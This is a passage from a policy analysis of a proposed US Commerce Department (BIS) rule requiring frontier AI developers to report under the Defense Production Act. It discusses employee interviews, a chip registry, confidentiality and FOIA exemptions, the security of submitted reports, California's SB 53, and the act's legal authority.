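Because whistleblowers have to decide to come forward, Palisade also proposed that BIS interview employees every quarter, choosing them from a company roster to hear from several teams. BIS would ask about their models' capabilities, their safety concerns and what they expected to happen next. An employee BIS had chosen would attract less suspicion than one who had asked to speak to the government.

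Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended similar interviews and pointed to precedents in nuclear security and aviation. They imagined a company where some employees are alarmed by a new system but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously, a problem that regular interviews would solve. Some evidence suggests that developers also find such interviews useful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's safety framework, which describes interviews with engineering teams as a source of "early warning signs of risks".

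The interviews would take a modest amount of time. Researchers from leading AI companies gave interviews of 40 to 60 minutes for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If BIS interviewed ten people for an hour each quarter at 15 companies, employees would spend 600 hours a year in interviews, or 12 percent of the hours BIS estimated for the whole rule. Preparation by company lawyers could easily take longer than the interviews. BIS would also need interviewers who understood the technology well enough to ask good follow-up questions.

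Getting candid answers would be harder. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers because they benefit financially from the company's success, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements or fear creating evidence for a lawsuit. It suggests private interviews with credible anonymity and a clear explanation of what employees may disclose. But if BIS chose people from a roster and arranged the meetings through the company, the company would know whom BIS had interviewed.

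One way around this is to interview so many people that no one stands out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests giving all employees visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like any other. It says this may be impractical at the largest companies, some of which have around 100,000 employees. Interviewing only relevant staff would reduce the number, but a company could lie about who they were. Palisade's roster has the same weakness, since a company could leave off the people who knew what it was hiding.

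Wasil and colleagues also proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. An inspector who worked there every day would soon notice if the roster was missing a team. This would be far more intrusive than a quarterly questionnaire, and companies would have to trust the inspector with many of their secrets.

### A registry of chips

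Interviews could help check test results and safety practices. For hardware, Chaudhry wanted BIS to compare reports from different companies. Chip makers would report large sales and the buyers' identities, cloud companies would report the chips in their datacenters, and developers would report the hardware they used for training. BIS would combine these reports in a registry of large clusters that listed individual chips.

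If a chip maker reported selling 60,000 H100s to a company that declared a cluster of 40,000, BIS could ask what had happened to the other 20,000. The company might have stored or resold them, and the registry would record resales to help BIS trace them. The buyer could hide the chips only with the seller's cooperation or a convincing explanation.

The registry would have required reports from companies that the draft did not cover. Selling chips is not an applicable activity, so BIS would have had to create a new duty for sellers. Tracking individual chips would also be laborious, since even the smallest reportable cluster contains tens of thousands of them and owners regularly replace those that fail. Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold, because a cluster of that size, about 5,000 to 10,000 H100s, could perform roughly 10^26 operations in a quarter.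 Many more owners would have to register at that threshold.

Under Chaudhry's proposal, sellers would also have to verify chips' locations within a year, by measuring how long each chip took to answer a coded message. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the sender. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method would therefore be better at confirming a declared location than at finding a missing chip. Chaudhry expected it to need at most a firmware update and some new software.

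A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. To check that, Chaudhry looked to features that record a chip's history or let it run only approved software, and suggested that licenses built into chips could one day be used to withdraw permission to run them. Such controls would go well beyond checking a report. They would also create a new security risk, because an attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to disable chips the defense industry relied on.

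The proposed timetable was ambitious. Within one year, chips subject to export controls would have to be able to sign messages and refuse unapproved firmware. Within two years, they would also need secure boot, which checks the software when a machine starts, and protected areas for sensitive data. Chaudhry noted that many chips already had some of these features. Chaudhry also acknowledged that the requirements for export-controlled chips might exceed BIS's authority under the order, and suggested that BIS adopt them separately.

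## How reports would be kept confidential and secure

In the Federal Register, BIS described the information in the reports as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. If a report leaked, competitors could learn a developer's plans, or a foreign intelligence service could learn how the developer protected its model weights.

Commenters raised concerns about confidentiality, meaning who may lawfully see a report, and security, meaning who can actually gain access to it. The trade associations worried about both. Existing law already provided most of the confidentiality protections they wanted, and only Congress could have provided the rest. The proposal was much weaker on security than on confidentiality.

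### Section 705(d) and the survey regulation

The DPA already restricted what BIS could do with the reports. Section 705(d) covers information that the President deems confidential or that the person providing it asks to keep confidential. No one may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully fails to report.

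The President delegated the power to make this decision to the Secretary of Commerce, among others, and the Secretary passed it on to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. BIS explained this delegation in the Federal Register (2015) when it issued its rules for industrial surveys.

One of those rules, 15 CFR 702.3, applies section 705(d) to surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces the rule on its website for companies that have to answer a survey. BIS treats every answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks. A company may still request confidential treatment, though BIS acknowledged that the request was probably redundant.

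BIS pointed out in 2015 that "confidential" here does not mean the classification level of the same name. The regulation therefore did not require officials to hold a security clearance to read reports, or to keep reports on classified computer systems.

The draft AI rule left some doubt about whether section 702.3 would protect companies' quarterly notifications. The section covers information that a company submits in response to a survey, meaning a questionnaire or other request for information, but a company would send its quarterly notification before BIS had sent it any questions. BIS wrote in the preamble that section 702.3 would cover everything companies submitted under the new rule, but did not say so in the draft regulation. Adding a sentence there would have removed the doubt. Without it, a careful company could have requested confidential treatment in every email.

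It is less clear whether section 705(d) would keep tips from employees confidential, which several safety groups wanted BIS to accept. The provision covers information "obtained under this section", and most of the section is about information that the government demands. But the section also lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and a voluntary tip might count as "otherwise". If so, the employee could request confidential treatment as the person providing the information. BIS would have needed to settle this before inviting tips.

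### The exemptions from public records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify its refusal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws*. Two exemptions were likely to matter for the AI reports.

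Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Under the test the Department of Justice quotes, that statute must leave the agency "no discretion", set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of information. Any statute enacted since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite the exemption expressly, but this requirement doesn't apply to Section 705(d), which dates from 1950.

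It is uncertain whether section 705(d) would have passed the rest of the test. The Under Secretary has discretion to disclose, so BIS would have had to argue that the section sets particular criteria or refers to a particular type of information. A very similar clause in the Export Administration Act of 1969 let officials disclose companies' confidential information if withholding it was contrary to the "national interest". In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that clause because it gave officials too much discretion. "National defense" is narrower, and the DPA defines it, so BIS would have had a better argument than the government had in 1978, but it could still have lost.

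The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) does not include section 705(d). The omission proves little by itself, because the list leaves out statutes that no court has considered as well as those that courts have rejected. But the list does include another part of the DPA, which protects what companies file with the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States. Congress stated in that part that the filings are exempt from FOIA, but included no such statement in section 705(d).

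The list also includes the current clause on export license applications. Congress replaced the rejected clause soon after the 1978 decision, and courts have accepted its successors. At least under Exemption 3, BIS could therefore protect a chip maker's application to export to China more confidently than it could have protected an AI developer's report.

Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, would have been more useful. Lower courts had long required agencies withholding commercial or financial information to show that its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on each store's food stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when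 its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary.

The same dispute shows that an agency relying on Exemption 3 needs a statute that both qualifies and covers the particular records. The Department of Agriculture had first relied on a statute protecting information from stores that apply to join the food stamp program. In 2014 an appeals court accepted that the statute qualified, which is why it appears on the Department of Justice's list, but ruled that it did not cover the payment figures.

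Most FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not forbid it to release the information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who does so can be imprisoned for up to a year and lose their job. Section 705(d) adds a similar prohibition for information obtained under the DPA. BIS therefore could not have released a developer's report at its own discretion, and a developer that learned of a planned release could have sued to stop it.

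### A journalist's request

If the proposed rule had been in force in August 2025, a journalist could have asked BIS for every notification and test result from a particular developer. A 1987 executive order would generally have required BIS to tell the developer about the request and let it object before releasing confidential business information.

Exemption 4 would almost certainly have covered the developer's training plans, because they are commercial, developers normally keep them secret, and BIS had promised confidentiality. BIS would still have had to release anything it could reasonably separate from the protected material. Test results the developer had already published would have been hard to call private, as would a datacenter address listed in local planning records. The journalist would probably have received a heavily redacted file with little new information.

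Even a refusal could have revealed information. If BIS had replied that it was withholding three notifications, the journalist would have learned that the developer was planning, or had recently undertaken, a reportable training run or cluster. BIS might therefore have refused to confirm or deny that it had any records, which courts allow when the existence of the records is itself exempt from disclosure.

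Raw test results are a harder case. If a developer had sent BIS instructions a model had given for making a pathogen, releasing them would be dangerous, but they might not count as commercial information. The appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that information is not commercial just because its release would have commercial consequences. BIS could have relied on Exemption 3 instead, despite the uncertainty about section 705(d). It could also have tried to classify the instructions, since classified information has its own exemption.

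The three trade associations wanted more certainty than this. CCIA acknowledged that section 705 offers protection but asked BIS to state explicitly in the rule that the reports would be exempt from FOIA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce devoted one sentence to requesting an exemption, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one.

BIS could not have created an exemption by regulation, because Exemption 3 requires a statute. A court would have decided for itself whether the existing exemptions applied. An explicit statement would have helped somewhat by assuring companies of privacy, a factor in the *Argus Leader* decision, and it could have clearly covered the notifications. But BIS had already given most of that assurance in section 702.3 and the preamble.

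Congress could have protected the reports much more by explicitly exempting them from FOIA in a statute. BIS would then not have had to show that each passage was commercial, so the pathogen instructions would have been safe from release. Since Congress amended FOIA in 2016, an agency relying on Exemption 4 has also generally had to show that it foresees harm from the release, unless another law prohibits disclosure. Exemption 3, which would have applied under such a statute, does not require this. The Center for AI Policy was already urging Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, and the associations could have asked for a FOIA exemption in the same law.

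### A request from Congress

A FOIA exemption would not have allowed BIS to withhold the reports from a congressional committee, because FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. Agencies do usually treat a request from an individual member like one from any other person. Whether BIS could have refused a committee would have depended on section 705(d), which does not mention Congress.

Congress has been clearer in other laws about its own access to confidential information. Under the U.S. Code provision on Federal Trade Commission investigations, the restrictions on disclosure are not intended to prevent disclosure to either house of Congress or to any committee. If Congress requests information that a company has marked as confidential, the Commission must notify the company immediately.

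From 1953 to 1992, the DPA's confidentiality clause had a second paragraph, about information the government had collected while controlling prices. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, that paragraph prohibited disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", except to Congress, its committees and the Justice Department.

BIS would probably have given the reports to a congressional committee after negotiating over the details. The old paragraph needed exceptions because it expressly prohibited sharing within the government, which the surviving one does not. Courts have also generally distinguished between giving information to a congressional committee and making it public. A company could argue that Congress knew how to make an exception for itself and did not make one in the surviving paragraph, but that argument is weaker.

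After that, the company would have had little control over the report, because the committee could have published it and the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. A notice requirement like the Federal Trade Commission's would have helped a company worried about this more than a FOIA exemption would. BIS could have adopted such a requirement in its own rule, but none of the three associations asked for one.

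### A transfer to the AI Safety Institute

MIRI wanted BIS to share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. The Institute employed people to test AI models and had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before release. It could therefore have judged better than BIS what a result meant, for example if a developer reported that its model had doubled novices' success at a laboratory task.

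The legal question is whether showing a report to another part of the government counts as disclosing it. The repealed paragraph again suggests that it does not, since Congress named other federal agencies when it wanted to exclude them. BIS's normal practice also suggests this, since BIS works with the agency that wants the results to choose which companies to survey.

A cautious government lawyer might still have wanted the Under Secretary to approve the transfer. That would not have been a serious obstacle, because the Under Secretary could have determined that withholding test results from the government's own testing experts was contrary to the national defense. An explicit FOIA exemption would not have affected the transfer, but it could have protected the Institute's copies, which would also have been open to FOIA requests.

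Companies had more reason to worry about where the information would go next. The Institute worked with its British counterpart and ran a consortium of outside organizations, including METR. Passing a report to any of them would clearly have been a disclosure. METR asked BIS for guidelines on how the agency could share the information internally and externally. Developers could have learned from them whether their test results might be sent to the British institute. BIS had offered no such guidelines, which would have addressed the companies' concern more directly than a statement about FOIA.

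### Deciding what to share

MIRI proposed sorting the information into tiers instead of treating it all alike.

| Tier | MIRI's examples | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Secret training methods; locations of model weights; details of cybersecurity | As few people as possible |
| Middle | Evaluation results and methods | Particular agencies or trusted partners, but not the public |
| Lower | General information that would do little harm if disclosed | A wider audience, without strict controls |

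The tiers would have been easier to apply if MIRI had sorted information by level of detail as well as subject. A model's score on a biology test could go in the middle tier, but a transcript in which the model explains how to make a pathogen belongs with the most closely guarded material, even though both are evaluation results.

Section 705(d) would have been an obstacle to the lower tier. BIS treats all survey answers as confidential, and to publish one it would have to determine that withholding it was contrary to the national defense, which is difficult to argue when the information is harmless. BIS could have changed its regulation to stop treating such answers as confidential, but a company could still have brought its answer back under the statute by requesting confidential treatment.

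BIS might have published combined statistics instead, but with at most 15 companies reporting, even these could have revealed a lot. If BIS had announced that two companies were planning training runs above the threshold, each would have learned that it had exactly one American competitor at that scale.

IAPS concentrated on how BIS would pass information on. It suggested criteria for deciding when particular organizations should receive it, and labels that would let BIS share a group of reports with a particular recipient for a limited period. For example, BIS could have used a label to share all results on finding software vulnerabilities with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for three months. Officials would then not have had to decide on each report separately, but BIS might have shared unusually sensitive information that nobody had read closely.

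IAPS's more ambitious suggestion would have reduced that risk by making BIS a clearing house for critical safety and security information. BIS would have processed and sorted the reports before sharing them, so CISA might have received a warning about a new kind of attack without the name of the model or the developer's training plans. This would have taken a lot of work by people who understood the reports, and MIRI warned that BIS would need suitable security expertise just to assess what it collected.

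IAPS also wanted to involve outside evaluators and civil society groups in the reporting process. Sharing confidential reports with them would have required a determination under section 705(d), which might not have been needed for sharing with another agency. The clearing house could have made that determination easier to justify, because BIS would have released a narrow warning instead of a company's full answers.

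BIS could have cooperated with other agencies in some ways without sharing reports. The Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to learn which innovations mattered to the armed forces. BIS could have used what it learned to write better questions.

MIRI expected that the risk of leaks might become an excuse for collecting less. It accepted that the government would have to protect the information carefully, but argued that its sensitivity should not be "a reason to allow insufficient reporting or oversight". This argument is persuasive for information that BIS would use. Weaknesses in a developer's security are sensitive for the same reason that BIS wanted to know about them, and if a report left them out, BIS would have learned little about whether the armed forces could rely on the model.

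But every additional copy of a secret is another that could be stolen, so the argument does not justify collecting secrets just in case they become useful. The argument also depends on BIS being able to keep them safe. A company that doubted this would probably have answered as vaguely as the rules allowed, so those who wanted fuller reports had as much reason as the industry to care about security. CCIA made the related point that better safeguards would build trust between BIS and the private sector.

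### What would have gone by email

The draft regulation required companies to email their notifications and affirmations, but left BIS to specify later how they should submit detailed answers. BIS generally uses an electronic system for its industrial surveys, so it may have planned something similar for AI developers. But it did not commit to this, and companies could not tell from the draft how they would have to send their most sensitive information.

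CCIA asked for something safer than "email submission as proposed in the rule", and SIIA thought email was a poor way to send sensitive information about AI models. Both objections would have mattered most for the detailed answers, which the draft did not require companies to email. SIIA may have been drawing on past experience, because it criticized the specific practice of encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately. It did not say whether companies had returned the January 2024 survey this way.

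SIIA's objection to that practice is sound. Sending the password in a second message protects the attachment from someone who intercepts only the first. It does not help if an intruder gets into the recipient's inbox, which holds both messages. The sender could solve this by giving the password over the phone, but an intruder could still read the attachment if an official saved the password or an unencrypted copy in the same email account.

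The short notifications also needed protection, because a foreign intelligence service would have liked to know when a leading developer was about to start its next large training run. BIS could have asked companies to use email only to say that they had something to report, and to send the details through a safer channel.

### The 2023 intrusion as a test

A recent breach at the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, showed the risks of email. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations, including the Commerce and State Departments. The more than 500 people affected included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was then restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

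The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks, explained how the hackers got in in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). When someone logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key so that Microsoft's other services will accept it. The hackers had obtained a key created in 2016 and used it to sign their own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let tokens signed with it open government accounts too. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

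With a forged token, the hackers did not need anyone's password, so strong passwords and a second login step would not have kept them out. If BIS's reporting address had been on the same service and the hackers had forged a token for it, they could have read every ordinary notification in the mailbox and opened any encrypted attachment whose password was in another message there.

METR's main proposal would have protected messages much better. Under it, BIS would publish an encryption key for its reporting address, with instructions for using it. A company would encrypt its message with this public key, and only someone holding the matching private key could decrypt it. BIS would never have to email the private key. If BIS had kept it on a separate device, the hackers would have found only unreadable messages.

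Email encryption does not normally hide the sender or the time, and it often leaves the subject line visible too, so anyone intercepting the messages could still have seen who had written and when. Because the mailbox had such a narrow purpose, they could have learned a lot from a company's name alone. BIS could have made the name less revealing by having every company on a fixed list write each quarter, whether or not it had anything to report.

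METR also recommended strict access controls, secure software and hardware, and automated defenses against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful message or revealing a password. The phishing defenses conflict somewhat with end-to-end encryption, because a mail server cannot scan the contents of a message it cannot decrypt. BIS would have had to check encrypted files after decrypting them, preferably on a machine isolated from the rest of its network.

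The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because it paid for detailed records of when someone opened an email and had set up an alert for unusual activity. The Commerce Department did not know that hackers had broken into its accounts until Microsoft told it. BIS would have needed similar monitoring wherever it kept the reports, since encryption does not detect attempted theft.

### File sharing and portals

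The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file sharing platform. This would have kept the reports themselves out of the mailbox, but its security would have depended on who held the keys. If the platform could decrypt files for anyone with a valid login, a forged token might have worked there too. If only certain BIS officials held the keys, the platform would have been about as safe as METR's encrypted email, and more convenient for large files.

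SIIA suggested a portal modeled on one that CISA runs, where companies that sell software to the government submit forms attesting that they follow secure development practices. A similar portal for AI reports could have checked each user's identity, recorded who opened which file and given BIS a single place to ask follow-up questions. But a description of how a developer protects its model weights is much more sensitive than an attestation form, so BIS would have needed stronger security than CISA's portal has.

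A portal also collects all the reports in one place, which makes it an attractive target. In January 2024 intruders got into another CISA portal, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held information about security at chemical plants. CISA said it had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruders had taken any, but it warned the companies that the intruders might have seen their files.

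SIIA's other recommendation addresses this risk. Whatever method BIS chose, SIIA wanted it to keep the information in an isolated environment, with careful access controls and limits on copying data out. An intruder who took over an official's email account would then have to break into a second system, and even there might be able to read only a few reports rather than download them all. Of the measures commenters proposed, this would probably have done the most to limit the damage from a successful attack.

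Isolating the reports would have made them harder to share with other agencies, but BIS could have invited the AI Safety Institute's experts to read test results inside the isolated system instead of sending copies. For recipients who needed less detail, it could have sent the kind of processed warning that IAPS had in mind.

CCIA wanted the rule to describe BIS's security protocols. A general description would have let companies judge the protocols and made it hard for BIS to abandon them without notice. Too much detail would have helped attackers and required BIS to amend the rule whenever it improved its systems. BIS could have put the general standards in the rule and the technical details in its instructions to companies.

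### Confidential reports under California's SB 53

California's legislature wrote a public records exemption into SB 53, which BIS could not do by regulation. The law exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and reports from protected employees. The state can withhold these documents without showing that they contain commercial information.

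SB 53 is also clearer than section 705(d) on the other two cases. The state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This requirement is a short version of the sharing criteria IAPS wanted from BIS, though it leaves the officials plenty of discretion.

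The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential way for developers to submit their summaries of internal risks. The office must protect these summaries from unauthorized access and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The law does not specify a technology, so it does not guarantee that California's system would withstand an attack like the one in 2023.

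California keeps less of the information secret than BIS would have. Developers must publish some documents themselves, and from 2027 the state must publish an anonymized summary of safety incidents every year. This resembles MIRI's tiers, except that developers do not have to give the state their secret training methods.

The state's exemption would not apply to copies of reports held by a federal agency. If California sent BIS an incident report, a journalist could request BIS's copy under FOIA. BIS could not cite SB 53 to withhold it under Exemption 3, which covers only information protected by federal statutes. It would have to rely mainly on the exemption for confidential business information, as it would have for most reports under its own rule.

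## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed a standing reporting duty

Unlike California's legislature, which could give state officials new powers when it passed SB 53, BIS had to rely on an existing law, the DPA. Congress wrote the act in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied during the Korean War. Section 705(a) clearly lets the government ask companies what they can produce. BIS wanted to go further and make companies report every quarter, with no end date, on the safety and security of AI models, including planned ones. No court ruled on whether the act allowed this.

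### How BIS derived its authority

Section 705(a), as BIS quoted it in the Federal Register, lets the President obtain information and require reports and record-keeping "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may do this when it is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to the enforcement or administration of the act. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

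BIS reasoned from this text to its rule as follows:

1. The power to obtain information includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.
2. "National defense" covers homeland security as well as military production, and the act itself links defense to the international competitiveness of US industry.
3. Defense suppliers already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive.
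4. The government must therefore be ready to ensure that such models are available, reliable and secure.
5. It needs up-to-date information to do this, so BIS must assess the AI industry continuously.

A court could have rejected part of this reasoning without striking down the whole rule. If it had found that the DPA did not cover safety testing, for example, BIS could still have asked how many models companies were building.

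### Opposition to the use of the act

By January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking Biden for using emergency powers under the DPA to make companies disclose information about advanced AI projects, according to a news report carried in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The administration answered that the threat to national security justified it. In March 2024, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on Biden's AI order titled "White House Overreach on AI".

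Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, set out the legal objections in detail, arguing that Biden had stretched the DPA beyond both its text and its history. The brief appeared three months after the comment deadline. It criticizes the executive order but does not discuss BIS's reasons for its rule, which answer some of the objections.

### A study or a standing duty

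BIS's ordinary surveys have a limited purpose. In November 2026, for instance, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. A survey like that ends when the agencies have their answer. The AI reporting requirement would have continued as long as companies met the thresholds, so it is hard to describe as an "industry study".

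The wording of section 705(a) favors BIS on this point. The power it grants "includes" industry studies, so they are only one example of what the government may do. The power to require reports by regulation also suits a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire.

BIS had a precedent for a standing duty, since its regulations already required US defense exporters to report every year on large "offset" agreements, side deals in which a foreign buyer of weapons gets something extra, such as a local factory. The precedent gives BIS only limited support, because Congress had specifically ordered those reports in 1992. A critic could reply that when Congress wanted a standing duty under the DPA, it created one, and that it had not done so for AI.

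The phrase "enforcement or administration" is a more serious limit, because the information must help the government carry out the act. BIS seems to have been thinking of Title III, which lets the President expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies. A count of models and clusters would clearly help the government decide whether to use these tools, but an annual survey could have supplied it. BIS had to justify quarterly reports by its interest in safety and security, where its authority was easier to dispute.

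BIS's existing survey regulation created a smaller difficulty, because section 702.2 bars BIS from sending out a survey until it has established the survey's scope and purpose and made sure that they are consistent with the DPA. The draft's catch-all topic had almost no defined scope, but BIS could have defined it in its instructions to companies.

### Safety and the meaning of "national defense"

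Mehra mainly objects that the information would be more useful for designing future AI regulation than for producing or protecting anything the armed forces need. Mayer Brown's advice to its clients gives this some support, because the firm expected the government to use the answers to make later policy.

The objection is stronger than the evidence Mehra's brief gives for it. The brief quotes passages about bias, the labeling of AI-generated content and the displacement of workers to show that the order targeted general social harms. Those passages come from the opening statements of purpose and principle, which apply to the whole order, but Section 4.2 concerns only large clusters and models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

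BIS also gave a defense reason for each kind of information it wanted. The strongest was the risk of enemy tampering, which it gave for asking about cybersecurity. Mehra's brief comes close to conceding this. It says courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. BIS's questions about how companies protected their training runs and model weights were similar.

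General safety testing is harder to connect to defense. The draft's definition of red-teaming included tests for discriminatory outputs, but whether a chatbot favors men when it screens job applications has little to do with military supply. Adopting METR's list of four hazards would therefore have made the rule legally stronger as well as clearer.

BIS could also have cited more of the DPA's definition of national defense. It quoted only the first sentence, which lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and some kinds of foreign assistance. The next sentence, which Mehra quotes, adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress added the infrastructure wording after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The act defines critical infrastructure as systems, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would debilitate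 national security, including the economy and public health.

This sentence could have supported questions about dangerous capabilities even if no defense supplier used the model. If a developer found that its model could break into the control systems of power plants, the government would need to know this to protect the electricity grid, whoever the developer's customers were.

The Center for AI Policy noticed that BIS had left critical infrastructure out of its background section and suggested adding it, since both the order and the DPA mention it. This would not have satisfied Mehra, who argues that the DPA's structure and history limit it to tangible needs such as shortages, even where infrastructure is involved. But the DPA's definition of national defense expressly includes protecting critical infrastructure, and protecting a power grid involves more than having enough transformers.

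### Models with no defense customer

BIS's claim that defense suppliers would need dual-use foundation models was a forecast. BIS cited company announcements and web pages about AI that flew aircraft, filtered radar signals and detected cyberattacks. These showed that the suppliers used AI, but BIS did not say that any of the products contained a dual-use foundation model, only that such models "could" improve them.

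Later events support the forecast. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. A general-purpose commercial model had become so important to the Pentagon that it considered compulsion.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concluded in an analysis of that dispute that Biden's order "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The order makes it harder for the company to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. But Biden used only the power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government make companies accept its contracts and prioritize them over other work. Legal authority to require information from a developer would not automatically allow the government to demand its product.

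Even if the forecast was right in general, a particular company might have been planning a model only to write advertisements. BIS could have answered that a study of industrial capacity has to include capacity that the armed forces are not yet using. A survey of shipbuilding would be incomplete if it left out a yard that built only ferries but could build naval vessels. This argument supports counting the advertising model and the cluster used to train it, but it gives little support for requesting all the model's test results, unless they reveal a danger to the country or its infrastructure.

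Mehra also compares the proposal with earlier uses of the act. Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into synthetic fuels during an energy crisis, and Trump and Biden used it to obtain medical supplies during the pandemic. By contrast, AI was not in short supply, and Mehra considers many of its risks speculative.

The contrast is real, but it doesn't settle the question. The statutory definition includes stockpiling, which prepares for needs that may never arise. Mehra accepts that the act covers foreseeable emergencies, so the disagreement is partly about how foreseeable the dangers of AI were. Presidents have also used the act in ways that don't fit Mehra's account, including to keep meat-processing plants open and to increase the supply of baby formula, though Mehra regards both uses as unlawful.

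The second Trump administration has continued to interpret national defense broadly. In October 2026 it announced $42 million toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). It relied on Trump's finding that natural gas capacity was critical to defense operations. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute that month, Grabow (2026) criticized administrations of both parties for subsidizing favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". These examples show what presidents have been willing to try, but they give BIS little legal support because the statutory definition names energy production but not AI.

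### How a court would have read the act

On 28 June 2024, about eleven weeks before BIS published its proposal, the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to defend their interpretations of the law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* was a challenge to another Commerce Department rule, which required herring boats to pay for onboard observers. Since the *Chevron* decision in 1984, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright* the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

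The DPA's special rulemaking procedure would not have protected BIS from *Loper Bright*. That procedure replaces only the general rulemaking provisions, and the Court based its decision on a separate section about judicial review (5 U.S.C. 706). A judge would therefore have decided independently whether the reliability of commercial AI models was part of "national defense". Judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency has held consistently for a long time, but BIS's use of the DPA for AI was new.

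*Loper Bright* also helps BIS, because the Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion and mentioned "appropriate" as a word that can do so. Section 705(a) uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A court would probably have decided for itself what purposes the information could serve, then given BIS some freedom to choose the information it needed for them. If the act allowed security reports, for example, a judge would have been unlikely to require them annually instead of quarterly. The decision therefore threatened BIS's questions about general safety more than its reporting schedule.

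Mehra thought a court might also apply the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), judges hesitate to find that Congress has given an agency a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear. Mehra argued that compliance might be expensive and might delay new products. But BIS's proposal required only disclosure, and the cost would have been negligible for the largest AI companies.

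The argument from political significance is better. Mehra counted 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024 and more than 120 in Congress, which suggests that legislators considered AI regulation an open and important question. Still, a questionnaire for at most 15 companies would have been unusually limited in scope for a major question, and most of the bills went well beyond asking companies for information.

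Broad words such as "in his discretion" have limits. Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the federal appeals court in Washington considered President Clinton's use of a similarly broad procurement law. Mehra reads the decision as requiring a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the statute's purposes. The court blocked Clinton's order because it conflicted with labor law, so its remarks about the nexus are not strong authority. The test is still sensible, and BIS would have passed it more easily for clusters and cybersecurity than for its catch-all topic.

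### What the commenters wanted from the law

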